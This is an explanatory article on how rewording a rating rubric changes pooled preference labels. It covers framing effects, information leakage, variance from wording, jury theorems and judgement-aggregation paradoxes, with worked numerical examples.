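# How Rewording a Rubric Changes the Pooled Preference Labels of Many Raters

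## Preference labels, rubrics and what makes two wordings equivalent

A preference label is a person's recorded answer about which of two items is better, or how good or harmful a single item is. Companies that build language models collect many such labels to train and compare their systems, and essay markers and tasting panels produce similar ones. One person's answer is a weak guide, so organisations ask many people and pool their answers. But all of those people work from a written question whose wording someone had to choose.

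Suppose 100 people read two answers to a medical query, A and B, and 58 pick A when asked "Which answer is more helpful?" Another 100 people from the same population read the same answers, and 41 pick A when asked "Which answer would be of more use to the person asking?" Most readers would take the two questions to mean the same thing, yet the majority choice changes from A to B. Chance differences between the groups could produce a gap of 17 percentage points, but rarely, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

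The raters in this example are what machine-learning researchers call annotators. The rubric is the question together with any criteria, definitions and answer options. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat rating as measurement in the social scientist's sense, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument to capture it, applies the instrument to items and checks the results. On that view, someone who rewords a rubric changes the instrument while hoping to keep the concept the same.

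Teams pool labels in several ways. Majority vote keeps the answer that most raters gave, and for numerical scores the usual choice is the mean. When raters compare many items in pairs, analysts often fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score and ties the scores to the chance of winning a comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and only the difference between them matters. The first group's 58 votes for A correspond to a − b = ln(58/42), or about 0.32, and the second group's 41 votes correspond to about −0.36. With many items, the analyst fits all the scores at once and ranks the items by score, even if raters never compared some of the pairs.

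The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, allows for raters of unequal accuracy. The analyst starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each rater gives each label to items with a given provisional label. The analyst then uses those estimates to weight the raters' judgments and re-estimate the labels, repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that every item has one true label. It also cannot detect an error that all raters share, because a rater who makes the same error as everyone else is estimated to be accurate.

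Teams usually judge label quality by computing how far raters agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters. If p is the share of items on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). Two raters who each choose "A" half the time and agree on 70% of items have c = 0.5 and a kappa of 0.4. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and for ratings on a scale it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

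High agreement among raters does little to rule out wording effects. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters may agree because they all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Two groups given different wordings could each reach a kappa of 0.8 and still return opposite majorities on many of the same items.

### Grades of equivalence

Two wordings are equivalent when a fully informed and consistent rater should answer both the same way. Rewordings vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

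| Change | First wording | Second wording | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered clauses | "Considering accuracy, which answer is better?" | "Which answer is better, considering accuracy?" | Nearly always |
| Synonym swap | "Which answer is more helpful?" | "Which answer is more useful?" | Depends on the word |
| Reversed question | "Which answer is better?" | "Which answer is worse?" | In logic, for two items |
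| Complementary description | "90% of patients survive" | "10% of patients die" | In logic |
| Renamed answer options | "harmful" or "harmless" | "unsafe" or "safe" | Only if the boundary stays put |
| Added definition | "Which answer is more helpful?" | The same, plus "Helpful means that the reader can act on it" | Seldom |

Reordering is the easiest kind of rewording to defend as equivalent, since it keeps every word and a rater who reads to the end of the sentence gets the same instructions. Lists of criteria are an exception, because some raters will assume the first criterion is the most important.

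Two wordings that look synonymous may not be equivalent, because raters can understand even a single word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels fail to reflect real preferences. They use "helpful" as an example: one rater reads it as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. "Of more use to the person asking" is arguably closer in meaning to actionable than to supportive. A rater who chose A in the opening case because it was kind to a worried patient could therefore switch to B under the second question without being careless or confused.

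Asking which of two items is worse is logically equivalent to asking which is better, since A is better than B exactly when B is worse than A. With three or more items, naming the best does not settle which is worst. Even with two, the wordings may not be equivalent in practice, because "worse" prompts raters to look for faults. If A has both greater merits and greater faults than B, a rater who looks for merits under one wording and faults under the other may pick A both times.

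A survival rate and a death rate give the same information because everyone either survives or dies. Rubric wordings that look complementary can differ, because raters may be unable to classify some claims as true or false. For example, an answer with 85% true claims, 5% false claims and 10% that nobody can check fails under "pass the answer if at least 90% of its claims are true" but passes under "fail the answer if more than 10% of its claims are false".

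Renaming the answer options can change a rater's label at the last step of answering. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which calls for machine-learning researchers to borrow from survey methodology, describes four steps: a respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms an answer and maps it onto the options offered. A rater may form the same view of a rude reply under both sets of options, but map it to "harmful" under one set and "safe" under the other.

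Adding a definition usually changes the question for at least one rater. If the rubric defines "helpful" in terms of action, the task stays the same for the one of the three readers who already had action in mind, but changes for the other two. Even if the definition only states what the question meant all along, and a *fully informed* rater would have answered the same way without it, any difference in the labels shows that the raters were not fully informed and that the old labels measured something else. Where the definition appears also matters. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents often fail to open definitions behind a link, and that when a question lists only common examples, respondents tend to leave out the less common cases.

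Adding an instruction to "bear in mind that the patient may be frightened" is a change that falls outside the scale. The instruction contains nothing false, but it puts one consideration ahead of others. Media researchers call this emphasis framing, and *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes it from equivalence framing, in which the same facts are presented differently.

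### Rewording the question and rewording the item

Survival and death rates differ from the other examples because they usually describe the thing being judged. In the best-known psychological experiments, the question stays the same while the description of the item changes. For instance, participants rate ground beef after reading that it is "75% lean" or "25% fat". Rewording a rubric leaves the item unchanged but changes what raters must do with it.

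Schoch, Yang and Ji, in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, raised this second kind of rewording with researchers who evaluate machine-written text. They contrast "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" with a neutral request to compare the two for fluency, and worry that the loaded version primes raters to favour A. The example is hypothetical, and it is easy to criticise because the loaded question presupposes that A is more fluent and leaves a rater who prefers B without a proper answer. Most rewordings of a rubric are subtler. Evidence from reworded items applies to these only if the same mechanism is at work, and the best-developed account of a mechanism concerns what people infer from a speaker's choice of words.

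### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (*Cognition*, 2006) that logical equivalence is the wrong standard. Two statements are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. They are *information equivalent* only if a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. A doctor's choice to quote the survival rate instead of the death rate is evidence about what the doctor thinks.

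Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, answer the objection that logically equivalent statements must support the same conclusions. They argue that an experimenter cannot convey a fact without wording it in some way. The participant therefore learns that somebody *said* "90% survive", and that event is not equivalent to somebody saying "10% die".

Let C be a background fact that matters to the judgement, such as that the treatment does better than most. Suppose speakers choose between two frames, "A" and "B", and are more likely to use "A" when C is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the listener's odds on C after hearing a frame equal the prior odds multiplied by P(frame | C) / P(frame | not C). That ratio is above one for "A" and below one for "B", so a listener who hears "A" should give C a higher probability than one who hears "B". Because C matters to the judgement,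 the two should judge differently.

All of this depends on speakers having such habits. In one experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. When black came up three times, 83% of participants with the mostly white die described the outcome in terms of black, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. Participants thus tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected. If a listener starts out thinking the two dice are equally likely, these figures imply that the chance the die was mostly white is about 70% after a report about black and about 21% after a report about white.

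Attitudes also influence the choice. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate either way, and then described it to a supervisor. They were much more likely to mention the team's successes when it was brilliant. Listeners pick up on such habits, apparently without noticing. People were asked to pour water from a full glass into an empty one and then hand over one of the two. They chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup". Their answers to questionnaires afterwards suggested that they didn't know what the experiment was about.

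Inferences of this kind can shift a judgement even when everyone reads the same wording. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) told some students that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots and others that he had missed 60%, then asked them to guess the typical player's record. Students who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, and students who read "missed" guessed 49%. The researchers then gave each guess to a new participant, who read a neutral description of the player (made 40%, missed 60%). Participants given a guess from the "made" group rated the player 5.50 out of 10 on average, and those given one from the "missed" group rated him 4.46. Students who simply read one frame and rated the player gave averages of 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed". In standardised terms, the effect of the guesses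 alone was about half the size of this ordinary framing effect, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The evidence that the frame changed the guesses is weaker than the evidence that the guesses changed the ratings. The frame's effect on the guesses was only just significant, and it narrowly missed significance when the researchers put back eight students they had excluded.

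In a labelling task, the speaker is the organisation that wrote the rubric. The question "How harmful is this answer?" may suggest to raters that the organisation had reason to expect harm, while "How safe is this answer?" would not. That hint is enough to change the mean when raters score single items, but in a comparison, a hint that both answers are probably bad favours neither. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same difficulty for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, where the leakage argument would require showing that a frame covering both options leaks information in favour of one. The argument therefore applies more strongly to absolute scores than to pairwise labels, unless the question itself favours one answer, as the loaded fluency question does.

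### Telling raters that the wording was random

Unlike a doctor, an organiser can have a computer draw the wording at random and can tell the raters so. If the draw doesn't depend on C, the ratio in Bayes' rule is one for either frame, and the listener can infer nothing about C from the wording. McKenzie and colleagues accept that random assignment makes a frame uninformative, but participants in ordinary experiments respond as they would to a normal speaker.

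It is less certain whether people would act on such an announcement. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a game in which a messenger chose a frame and a guesser inferred the reference point behind it. When both players gained from a correct guess, the frames carried information and guessers used it. When the messenger gained from wrong guesses, messengers stopped choosing frames by the reference point and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from them. People can evidently stop making the inference. But in six experiments with 1,211 participants, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found that opposed interests reduced the framing effect consistently, while limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced it only sometimes. A random draw is closer to limiting the speaker's freedom,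 so the announcement should help somewhat, but an organiser would be unwise to count on more.

Drawing at random between "helpful" and "useful" also doesn't remove the difference in meaning between the two words. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, asks whether even the extra information in paired frames, usually attributed to how people use the sentences, might be part of what the sentences mean. If it were, no announcement about the draw could cancel it.

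Equivalence therefore has to be argued for separately for each pair of wordings. Logical equivalence can often be checked by reading, but according to Sher and McKenzie's entry *Framing Effects*, checking information equivalence requires empirical study of how people choose their words. Even the field's most famous pair, from the "Asian disease" problem, is disputed. Participants choose between programmes against an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and the safe programme is described as either saving 200 or letting 400 die. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* objects that "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, while the description of the gamble covers everyone. A later replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, disputes how much of the effect this omission can explain.

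Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem with Amos Tversky, eventually proposed letting the people making the choice decide whether two versions differ enough to justify different answers. This test is appealing for rubrics and easy to run, but the results may not be what organisers expect. McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both descriptions of the same beef and asked how reasonable it was to rate it differently, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the midpoint. Participants who had rated it the same under both descriptions averaged 3.3, while those who had rated it differently averaged 6.4, so on the whole the second group saw little to correct.

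Readers can't argue that two wordings are equivalent if researchers don't publish them. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 with human evaluations, 8 reported the questions that raters saw. They add that studies use the same name, such as "fluency", for different criteria, and different names for the same criterion.

### The rater, the label and the ranking

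Even when everyone accepts two wordings as equivalent, asking whether the wording matters can mean asking whether each rater answers consistently, whether the pooled label stays the same, or whether the items keep their order.

In the opening case, we know only that the pooled label flipped. Each rater saw one wording, so we cannot tell from the counts which raters would have changed sides. We can infer from them that, leaving sampling error aside, at least 17 in every 100 raters would answer differently under the other wording. The true number could be far higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 40 raters in 100 change their answers, 20 in each direction, the vote count stays the same.

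A rater who chooses a different answer when the rubric is reworded isn't necessarily making a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues note that a rational person's values may not be precise enough to rank every pair of options. Suppose a rater thinks a point of accuracy is worth somewhere between two and three points of clarity. An answer that scores 5 on both is then better than one that scores 4 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. If the second answer scored 7.5 for clarity, the rater's values would no longer determine which is better, so choosing one answer under the first wording and the other under the second would be consistent with those values. Whether people have settled preferences at all is a separate question, which researchers study by asking the same rater twice.

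Rewording a rubric can change items' labels without changing their ranking. If a new wording lowers every item's mean score by half a point, items just above a cut-off drop below it, but the order stays the same. The ranking can also change while the labels stay the same, as when two posts with mean harm scores of 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 trade places but the majority still calls both harmful. Stable labels matter to a moderator deciding whether to remove a post, while a company choosing between two models needs a stable ranking.

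## Which wording effects disappear when many labels are pooled

Adding raters averages out wording effects that push different raters in different ways, but it does not reduce effects that push all raters the same way. Splitting a label into parts helps show how much of each effect remains.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a human label into the item's true value and three errors, which come from the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies and passing circumstances such as tiredness. In their illustration, an annotator without medical expertise twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which reflects a lasting tendency. The same annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but rejects the claim the next time, and that error is noise.

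Wording adds more terms. Suppose an organisation has a set of equivalent wordings and picks one of them at random. The label that rater i gives to item j under wording k is then

label = v_j + r_i + w_k + d_jk + t_ik + e_ijk

| Term | Name | Example on a harm scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| v_j | Item value | A post averages 3.2 over all raters and wordings |
| r_i | Rater's tendency | One rater scores half a point above the average rater |
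| w_k | Common wording effect | "How harmful is this?" raises every post by 0.3 |
| d_jk | Item-by-wording effect | "Unsafe" raises bad medical advice and lowers insults |
| t_ik | Rater-by-wording effect | "Harmful" makes one rater stricter and another more lenient |
| e_ijk | Noise | A tired rater clicks 4 instead of 3 |

The item value v_j is an average, so it may differ from the truth. If every rater misjudges a post under every wording, v_j includes that error, and pooling more labels will not reveal it. The other terms are deviations from averages, and each has a mean of zero. For instance, if a wording made raters stricter overall, w_k would include the average increase in strictness, and t_ik would include only each rater's difference from that average.

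Now let n raters judge item j under the same wording. Adding up their labels and dividing by n gives

mean label = v_j + w_k + d_jk + (average of the n values of r_i) + (average of the n values of t_ik) + (average of the n values of e_ijk)

The first three terms come through whole because all n labels contain them. The rest differ from rater to rater, so high and low values offset each other. For independent raters, the variance of an average of n such values is the variance of one value divided by n. Writing σ² for the variance of each term, the variance of the error in the mean label is

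σ_w² + σ_d² + (σ_r² + σ_t² + σ_e²) / n

The part outside the brackets is the wording variance, which an organisation can reduce only by using more wordings. If it draws K wordings independently and divides the n raters equally among them, the wording variance becomes (σ_w² + σ_d²) / K, and the part in brackets still shrinks as n grows.

The rater-by-wording effect averages out only over the population that the raters come from. If a company recruits nurses to stand in for patients, hiring more nurses will not remove the error caused by any difference in how the two groups react to the word "harmful".

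### The limit on what more raters can achieve

Suppose the share of raters choosing A averages close to 50% over all equivalent wordings and varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The 3 is assumed for illustration; a real figure has to come from data collected under several wordings. A single vote near an even split has a standard deviation of 50 points, so with n votes the sampling error of the share is 50/√n points. The total error is √(3² + 50²/n) points.

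| Raters | Wordings | Sampling error | Wording error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 400 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

With 100 raters, the choice of wording matters little and using four wordings barely helps, but with 2,500 raters it accounts for nine-tenths of the error variance. In this example, 400 raters spread over four wordings do slightly better than an unlimited number who all read the same one. This gain depends on the four wordings having separate effects. If all four use the word "helpful", dividing raters among them won't remove that word's effect.

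Survey statisticians met this problem with interviewers, who each influence the answers of everyone they question. According to Scott and Davis (2001), in *Estimating Interviewer Effects for Binary Responses*, this multiplies the variance of a mean by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is an interviewer's caseload and ρ is the correlation between two answers that the same interviewer collects. They apply the formula to a New Zealand study in which 13 medical experts reviewed hospital records for injuries caused by care. The correlation was only about 0.04, but the caseloads were so large that the variance was 29 times what independent reviews would have given. The factor was 6.4 in an analysis that ignored the reviewers. Scott and Davis advise some caution about these figures, because the study did not assign reviewers to hospitals at random.

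Giving all raters the same wording correlates their labels, just as using one interviewer for every respondent correlates their answers. In the example above, ρ is only 3² / 50², or 0.0036, but with 2,500 raters it multiplies the variance by 10, so the panel is only as precise as about 250 raters who each answer a freshly drawn wording. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are in general equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit of that number for votes with a constant correlation as 1/ρ, which here is about 278 raters, however many the organisation pays.

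The votes alone do not show the wording variance. If 53% of 2,500 raters choose A, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1 percentage point, which puts the result three standard errors from a tie. Including the wording variance raises the standard error to 3.2 points, so the result is less than one standard error from a tie.

### Inconsistent raters and stable majorities

Wording effects that cancel out in the pooled label can still make individual raters look very unreliable. Suppose 52 of 100 raters choose A and 48 choose B, and all of them then answer again under an equivalent wording. If 20 raters switch in each direction, A still leads 52 to 48, even though 40 raters changed their answers. But if only 5 raters switch, all from A to B, then B wins 53 to 47.

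Let x be the number of raters who switch from A to B when the rubric is reworded, and y the number who switch from B to A. The share of inconsistent raters depends on x + y, but the change in the vote depends on x − y. B overtakes A when x − y is more than half of A's lead. If A leads by 4 votes, a net loss of 3 is enough.

A low rate of switching gives the pooled label some protection, because x − y cannot be larger than x + y. If 5 raters in 100 switch, a majority of 56 to 44 survives even if all 5 leave it. An organisation can infer little about the pooled label from a high rate unless it also knows the directions of the switches. In the model, switches that balance come from rater-by-wording effects and noise, while a surplus in one direction, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the common and item-by-wording effects.

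Some wordings merely confuse people. If a question is so convoluted that every rater has a 20% chance of ticking the wrong box, A's expected share drops from 52% to 51.2%, because A has more raters to lose than B does. A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so the organisation needs nearly three times as many raters to detect it with the same confidence. But A is still ahead on average, so hiring more raters works here.

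A one-directional shift flips more majority labels when the votes are close. Suppose a new wording raises the share of raters who answer "harmful" by 3 points on every post. Only posts between 47% and 50% change their majority label. If 1,000 posts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about 30 flip, but if they are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, about 150 do. Two organisations could therefore report very different flip rates for the same pair of wordings because one works with harder cases. In practice the shift would also be smaller for lopsided votes. Under Scott and Davis's model for yes-or-no answers, a wording change that moves an even split by 3 points moves a 10% share by only about 1 point.

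### What cancels when raters compare two answers

An organisation that only compares items can ignore some of the error that matters to one applying a cut-off. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that divides measurement error by source, has separate formulas for the two purposes. According to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the error in an absolute score includes every effect other than the true differences between the people measured, while the error in a comparison includes only effects that interact with those people. For labels, w_k therefore adds to the error in an item's score but cancels out of the difference between two items scored under the same wording. The item-by-wording term d_jk remains in both.

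A wording that changes only w_k makes raters more severe or more lenient towards everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of human markers, which has one term for a rater's severity on a given test item and another for the rater's bias towards a particular candidate.

The Bradley-Terry model shows why severity cancels in pairwise labels. If a harsher wording lowers the scores of both answers by s, the chance that A wins is

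exp(a − s) / (exp(a − s) + exp(b − s)) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

because exp(−s) is a factor of every term and divides out. Raters may think much less of both answers and still choose exactly as before.

A change in how raters weigh the criteria works differently. Suppose each answer's score is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its clarity, with A at 8 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, and B at 7 for both. Under one wording, raters give accuracy a weight of 0.66 and clarity 0.34:

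a = 0.66 × 8 + 0.34 × 6 = 7.32 and b = 0.66 × 7 + 0.34 × 7 = 7.00

The difference is 0.32, which gives A about 58% of the votes. Under another wording, the weights are 0.32 and 0.68:

a = 0.32 × 8 + 0.68 × 6 = 6.64 and b = 0.32 × 7 + 0.68 × 7 = 7.00

The difference is now −0.36, and A gets about 41%. These are the two results in the opening medical query, so a shift of attention from accuracy to clarity would be enough to produce them. If the second wording also made raters two points harsher, the scores would fall to 4.64 and 5.00, but the vote would be the same.

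Reweighting can flip a pair only when each answer is better in some respect. If A had been better on both accuracy and clarity, every positive set of weights would have favoured it. Reweighting is therefore a concern for pairs that force a trade-off, which are often the pairs where an organisation most needs human judgement.

A wording can also stretch or compress the whole scale, for example by making raters less sensitive to all differences. If it halves both scores, the measured difference between the answers falls from 0.32 to 0.16. A keeps its majority, but its share drops from 58% to 54%.

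The effect of severity does not cancel out in some common designs. If raters can reply "neither answer is acceptable", a harsher wording moves votes into that option, and perhaps more of A's votes than B's. If raters score each answer from 1 to 5 and the analyst derives preferences from the scores, a harsh wording can lower both scores to 1 and create ties. And if "How harmful is this?" lowers the score of a blunt answer more than that of a gentle one, the wording changes the difference between the two answers as well as the overall severity.

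### The jury theorem when everyone reads the same question

The belief that a large panel's majority will be right even when some members are wrong has a formal basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each member is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (for odd numbers) and approaches 1, because the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach the correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

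Anything that influences all the raters makes their votes correlate, even if they never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine economic advisers who cannot communicate but all err because they consult the same misleading data. Their companion paper, *Independent Opinions?* (2013), has an example closer to wording, in which sunny weather makes jurors see the good in a defendant. The weather has no bearing on the crime, but one juror's vote for innocence is evidence that the sun is out, and so that the next juror will vote the same way. A shared wording has the same effect on raters' votes. To someone who doesn't know which wording the organisation drew, each vote for A is evidence that the wording favours A, and so that other raters will vote for A.

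If we hold the wording fixed, the votes can be independent again, but their majority then converges on whatever that wording favours. If the 58% and 41% in the opening case are the true population shares, two raters, one for each question, give different answers about 51% of the time. Two panels of 101 raters reach different majorities about 92% of the time. Two panels of 1,001 almost always do, and each would report its result with great confidence.

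A large panel can be less accurate than a single rater. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, each voter has a 0.99 probability of being right on the easy half of the problems and 0.49 on the difficult half. One voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a huge panel is right only half the time, since it always gets the difficult problems wrong. This can also happen with less extreme probabilities. Suppose A is the correct answer, half of the equivalent wordings lead 60% of raters to choose it, and the other half lead 48% to do so. With one wording drawn at random, a single rater is right 54% of the time, a panel of 101 about 66% of the time and a panel of 2,501 about 51% of the time. The early gains come from averaging out individual error, but beyond some size, adding raters mostly makes the panel's answer depend more on which wording it was given.

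Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's premises with weaker ones. Votes need to be independent only given the problem and all the common causes of the votes. Across problems, a voter's chance of being right must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. The numerical examples above break this second condition. Under these premises, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems on which most voters tend to be right, plus half the share on which they are evenly split. For example, if 80% of a rubric's equivalent wordings lead most raters to the right answer and the rest lead most raters to the wrong one, the accuracy of a panel working from one randomly drawn wording approaches 80% as the panel grows.

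*Odds Law* proves that a majority of correlated voters still converges on the truth, only more slowly, if shared influences never pull voters below an even chance of being right. If a wording cuts the share of correct votes from 60% to 55%, the organisation can make up for it by paying for more raters, but more raters cannot fix a wording that cuts the share to 48%. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) shows that large groups can still find the correct answer under a suitable voting rule if the average correlation between voters becomes small as the group grows. That correlation stays the same with a single wording but falls if the organisation adds wordings along with raters. In the example with 60% and 48%, a large panel spread evenly over all the wordings would give A, the correct answer, about 54% of its votes and would almost certainly choose it.

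All of this assumes that there is a correct answer, which is doubtful for many preference labels. The encyclopedia entry suggests that political votes often suffer from an ambiguous question, such as whether a presidential election asks who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. If "helpful" is ambiguous in the same way, two opposite majorities may each be right about a different question. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jamie Terence Kelly's *Framing Democracy* argues that framing is less of a problem for theories of democracy that require little of citizens' judgement than for theories that need citizens to be right. By analogy, framing might matter less to an organisation that only wants to record what people prefer. The reviewer objects that people can have good reason to mind what framing does to their reasoning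 even when nobody can identify a correct result. A company that collects preferences also has a more practical problem if the majority prefers A under one wording and B under another that the company regards as equivalent. "What people prefer" then doesn't yet identify a single result, and a larger panel will only measure one of the two more precisely.

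## Why an overall question and its separate criteria can yield different majorities

Two equivalent rubrics can produce opposite majorities even if every rater is a consistent chooser. Take a rubric under which answer A beats answer B if and only if A is more accurate and at least as safe. The organisation can ask raters the overall question, or it can ask about each criterion and apply the rule itself. Three raters all accept the rule and apply it correctly:

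| | Is A more accurate? | Is A at least as safe? | Does A win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A wins on the separate criteria, because raters vote two to one that it is more accurate and two to one that it is at least as safe, but it loses two to one on the overall question. Each rater's answers are consistent across the two rubrics. In the additive error model, wording changes a pooled label by changing individual labels, whereas here the result depends on whether the organisation combines the criteria before or after counting the votes.

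A larger panel doesn't remove the conflict. If 300 raters split in the same proportions, two-thirds still say yes on each criterion and only one-third say that A wins. If a share p says yes on accuracy and a share q on safety, the share that says yes on both can be as low as p + q − 1. With 74% on each criterion, as few as 48% may say yes on both. If raters' answers on the two criteria are unrelated, the share is p × q, so 70% on each gives 49%. Conflict is more likely with longer checklists. If 87% of raters say yes on each of five unrelated criteria, just under half say yes on all five.

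When the rule joins its criteria with "and", the itemised rubric is always at least as favourable to A as the overall question, because any majority that thinks A meets both criteria is also a majority for each. With "or", the itemised rubric is never more favourable than the overall question. Suppose a post breaks a forum's rules if it is a threat, an insult or spam. One rater sees only a threat, another only an insult and the third only spam. All three say that the post breaks the rules, but each ground loses by two votes to one, so under the itemised rubric the post does not break them.

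### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars call this problem the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that it affects far more than majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements and a compound of them, such as "both are true". No pooling rule can meet all of these conditions:

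- It works for every combination of judgements that are consistent for each person.
- It treats all people alike.
- The collective judgement on a statement depends only on people's judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- The collective judgements are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

In the three-rater case, two raters accept "A is more accurate", two accept "A is at least as safe" and two accept "A does not win". Because the statements have equal support, a rule that treats all raters alike and all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Either result contradicts the rubric, because accepting them means that A meets both criteria but does not win, and rejecting them means that A wins despite failing both.

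Relaxing the third condition, so that the rule still pools each statement separately but may use a different method for each, helps little. For two criteria and their conjunction, *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that, under mild constraints, the only consistent rules are oligarchies, which accept a statement when every member of some fixed group accepts it. If all raters count equally, that group is the whole panel, so a single dissenter among 1,000 raters can block A.

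Restricting the first condition is more promising. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the paradox disappears if the raters can be ordered so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the middle rater on every statement. Raters who differ only in strictness can be ordered this way, from most lenient to most strict. The three raters above can't, because raters 2 and 3 disagree about where A's weakness lies.

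### Choosing the questions to get the answer

Someone who knows the raters' opinions can exploit the dilemma. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to predict inflation, although two of its three members disagree. The chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others, whether GDP will grow and whether growth implies inflation. One member accepts both statements, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each statement passes by two votes to one, which commits the board to a prediction that most of its members reject.

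Dietrich assumes that members' own judgements stay the same whatever the agenda, which makes them consistent choosers. He also requires the pooled judgements to be complete and consistent. He then defines three kinds of protection against whoever sets the questions.

| Agenda-insensitivity | What the setter cannot reverse | Pooling rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The collective answer to a question that stays on the agenda | Those that pool each question separately and change coherently when questions are added |
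| Full | Any conclusion that follows from the collective answers, even if nobody asked about it directly | With more than one question, only rules that copy one fixed rater or always give the same result |
| Focal | A conclusion that every rater accepts | Those that always return the complete set of answers of some rater, not necessarily the same one each time |

"Coherently" here means that when questions are added to the list, there is at least one way to fill in the raters' answers to them that leaves the results for the original questions unchanged. The focal row also assumes that if all raters give identical answers, the rule returns those answers.

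An organisation choosing between an overall question and its criteria needs something close to full insensitivity, because raters state the verdict on A under one rubric and only imply it under the other. Requiring unanimity reconciles the two rubrics in the opening case, because all raters accept both criteria exactly when they all say that A wins. But it fails for the forum post, which everyone condemns on different grounds.

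Even basic and focal insensitivity are hard to combine. Dietrich proves that a rule that satisfies both and respects unanimous sets of answers must copy one fixed rater for almost every agenda of three or more questions, including one with two criteria and their conjunction. On that agenda, the unanimity rule satisfies basic insensitivity but not focal insensitivity. In the three-rater case, its result is that A is neither more accurate nor as safe, although every rater thinks A is at least one of these.

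A rule that returns the answers of the rater who differs least from the others has the opposite fault. When the form has only the two criteria, the rule picks rater 1, who differs from each of the others on one answer, while raters 2 and 3 differ from each other on both. A therefore wins. If the organisation adds "Does A win?" to the form, every pair of raters differs on exactly two answers, and the three raters tie.

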